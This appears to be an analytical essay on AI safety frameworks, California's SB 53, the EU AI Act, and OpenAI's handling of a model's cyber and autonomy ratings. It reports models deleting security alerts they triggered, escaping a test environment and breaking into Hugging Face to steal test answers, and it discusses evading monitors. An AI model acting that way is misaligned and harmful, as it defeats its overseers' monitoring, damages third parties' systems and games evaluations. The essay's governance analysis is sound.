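The framework's purpose partly supports both readings. OpenAI can argue that a model that hacks well but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to escape or to sabotage months of research, so strict safeguards would add a burden without much protection. But in 2025 OpenAI had tests for hacking and none it trusted for long-range autonomy. A careful drafter in that position would make the safeguards depend on hacking ability, which could be measured, and let the company show afterwards, with evidence, that a model lacked autonomy. The framework, read as a whole, does this. I think the Midas Project's reading is better, although OpenAI's is arguable and a court might not impose a large penalty for acting on it.

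A company punished under an unclear law can complain that it had no fair warning. That complaint is weak here because OpenAI wrote the unclear words, and courts tend to interpret truly ambiguous wording against whoever drafted it. OpenAI's note also could not have amended the framework, because SB 53 requires a company to publish a modified framework clearly and conspicuously, and a paragraph deep in a long system card doesn't meet that requirement.

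### Evidence about an ability with no test

OpenAI's framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this and no settled threshold. It relied on its own experts' judgement and on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests tasks done through a computer's command line. Without a threshold, no score on these proxies could have shown that the model had the ability.

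The system card contains evidence on both sides. In OpenAI's Cyber Range exercises, a model must break into a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 exercises, up from 8 for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts it had set off, and completed the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model keep making progress on hard problems after tens of hours.

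However, the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and recovery across several stages of an attack. In other tests by Irregular, a security company, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions.

The Cyber Range result is also weaker than it looks, because a model passes an exercise if it succeeds once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds only a tenth of the time would pass with probability

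1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

Twelve passes out of 15 show that the model could sometimes run a whole attack by itself, but not that it could do so reliably. That may be enough for a criminal who can try again, but 15 failed attempts would probably expose a model trying to slip past its own developer's monitors.

This evidence doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so the outcome depends on what OpenAI should do when it can't tell. OpenAI assumed the model had the hacking ability because it couldn't rule it out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, given that the company's previous model already led the public rankings for completing tasks alone.

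Cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy also overlap. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate "end-to-end cyber operations" against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that can do that without help meets much of the definition of long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the clause.

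### What officials have done since

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The steps it has announced since then concern a later event.

In July, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model host, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that the models had apparently worked alone for days. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. For models like these, both readings of the clause lead to the same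 requirement.

The incident isn't direct evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier. But OpenAI described this danger in its 2025 framework, so pointing to it now isn't hindsight. If a company waits for a good test of autonomy before adding the safeguards, it may first learn how autonomous its model is from an incident.

Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought they had, but saw room for dispute because the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the models used might not qualify. But that phrase applies to only one of the threshold's two criteria. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, regardless of the severity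 of the flaws it uses.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. On 18 August it announced preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical on 1 September. The promise to halt therefore had some effect, but it applies only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI decides what that standard is.

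Several states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that they intended to take "decisive action" over the break-in (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 15 November. The Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The lawsuit's claims are public nuisance and deception about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

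Those claims are much older than SB 53, and a court can decide whether OpenAI endangered or misled people without deciding what "in conjunction with" applies to in a table. That makes the claims attractive to a prosecutor, but it may leave the meaning of the clause unsettled.

### Europe names someone to change the numbers

The European Union's AI Act handles ageing thresholds differently. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The legislators expected this number to age, so they instructed the European Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, as technology develops. The Commission does this by delegated act, a regulation that changes technical parts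 of a law without reopening the whole law.

Better algorithms are one reason to change the number. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.8 each year. At that pace, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with

10²⁵ / 2.8² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴

operations, and the equally capable new model would fall well below the threshold. The Commission can lower the number. It can also designate a single model that falls below it, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. It may update those criteria too.

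This removes the choice between a fixed-edition and a current-edition reading. The published number applies until the Commission publishes a new one, which then applies to everyone. A benchmark's maintainers can't change anyone's duties by issuing a new edition. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a delegated act, extendable by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. LiveCodeBench's maintainers answer to no one for how a new release affects Magic's promise. California has no equivalent process, because its 10²⁶ figure is in the statute. A state department will recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

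Article 51 of the EU AI Act determines only which models the extra duties cover. Companies still write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, under a Code of Practice they can sign to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers and test their models with methods that are at least state of the art.

Under the Code, a company could not keep using edition 1 of Test T once the test's answers had leaked, because it would no longer be state of the art. But the Code doesn't specify what score on the next test is equivalent to 50% on edition 1. The company has to work that out itself, record the change and the reasons for it, and send the updated framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can at least see the conversion and question it.

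The Code also helps when a company discovers that an old test was faulty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't clearly require the company to revisit earlier ratings after it found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the Code, commits the company to updating its report on a model covered by the AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". A serious fault in a test that supported the decision to accept the risk should qualify.

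A company can check whether its model scored above 50%, but if the law requires state-of-the-art evaluations, it can't be sure that one it designs this spring will still qualify in the autumn. Experts could disagree about whether SWE-bench Verified stopped being state of the art in February 2026, when OpenAI published its audit, or months earlier, when scores stalled. The companies that build the best tests also help to set the standard that regulators apply to them. And a delegated act takes months to come into force, which is slow compared with the changes METR made to its own suite in early 2026.

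### Whether enforcement makes frameworks vaguer

Under SB 53, a company can be penalised for breaking a promise but not for promising little. Johnston told Nolan that the law requires companies to do little more than adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If a company promises to stay below a published score, the attorney general needs only the score to prove a violation, whereas proving that a company failed to keep risk "acceptable" takes experts and a long trial. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer promise.

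OpenAI's documents are the best evidence that this matters. On 28 May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it published the Frontier Governance Framework and declared it to be its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two documents treat cybersecurity differently:

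| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | High | Tier 2, in nearly the same words |
| What that means for use inside OpenAI | Safeguards against misalignment, at High standard | Use may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Model finds and exploits unknown flaws alone in many well-defended systems | Critical | Tier 3, in the same words |
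| What that means for development | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who manages changes to the text | Safety Advisory Group, then company leadership | Legal department, with board oversight of material changes |

The thresholds hardly changed, but the consequences of crossing them became vaguer. The document that SB 53 now makes enforceable contains neither the disputed clause nor the promise to halt. In it, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but it gives this as an example of past practice and doesn't commit to doing it again. Autonomy now falls under loss of control, where most of the tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially".

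The framework OpenAI published in May doesn't settle the February complaint, because it couldn't excuse a breach in February. The complaint assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework for SB 53 at the time. Nolan's February article treated the Preparedness Framework as binding, but by July Nolan was calling it voluntary. Anyone who finds OpenAI breaking the Preparedness Framework today can no longer assume that the company has also broken SB 53.

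In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary one, according to the news site TensorFeed. SB 53 lets a company weaken its compliance framework as much as it likes, provided the framework still covers the required subjects. The company has to publish and justify any material change, however, so TensorFeed is right that it can't weaken the framework quietly.

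xAI's removal of its 50% limit on dishonesty, six months after SB 53 took effect, fits the same pattern. Yet much of the evidence points elsewhere. Most frameworks used verbal thresholds before any law enforced them, and OpenAI stripped the lower levels out of its framework five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic loosened its promises in the voluntary policy, where the penalties don't apply, and later in the year made its definition of doubled progress more exact. The European Code arrived at about the same time as SB 53 and brought its own language of tiers and acceptable risk, so the new wording may owe as much to Brussels as to fear of California.

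The penalty is also small. For a company just above the revenue limit, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a far smaller share of OpenAI's. A company would probably worry more about the lawsuit, the disclosure of internal documents and the press coverage.

The law has also made OpenAI promise more in some ways. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework uses SB 53's much lower figures and covers manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The 2026 revisions suggest that if the law lets a company have two frameworks, it will keep its firmest "then we will stop" promises in the one nobody can enforce. They don't show that enforceable frameworks must have vaguer thresholds.

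Legislators could remove that option by putting some of the consequences into the law. OpenAI asked California to do something like this in August, after the Hugging Face incident. It wanted SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen security, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, which would struggle to pay for them. A revenue limit like the one SB 53 already uses for frameworks would spare most small developers that cost. A statutory duty to monitor would have covered GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI could not have narrowed the duty with a note in a system card.
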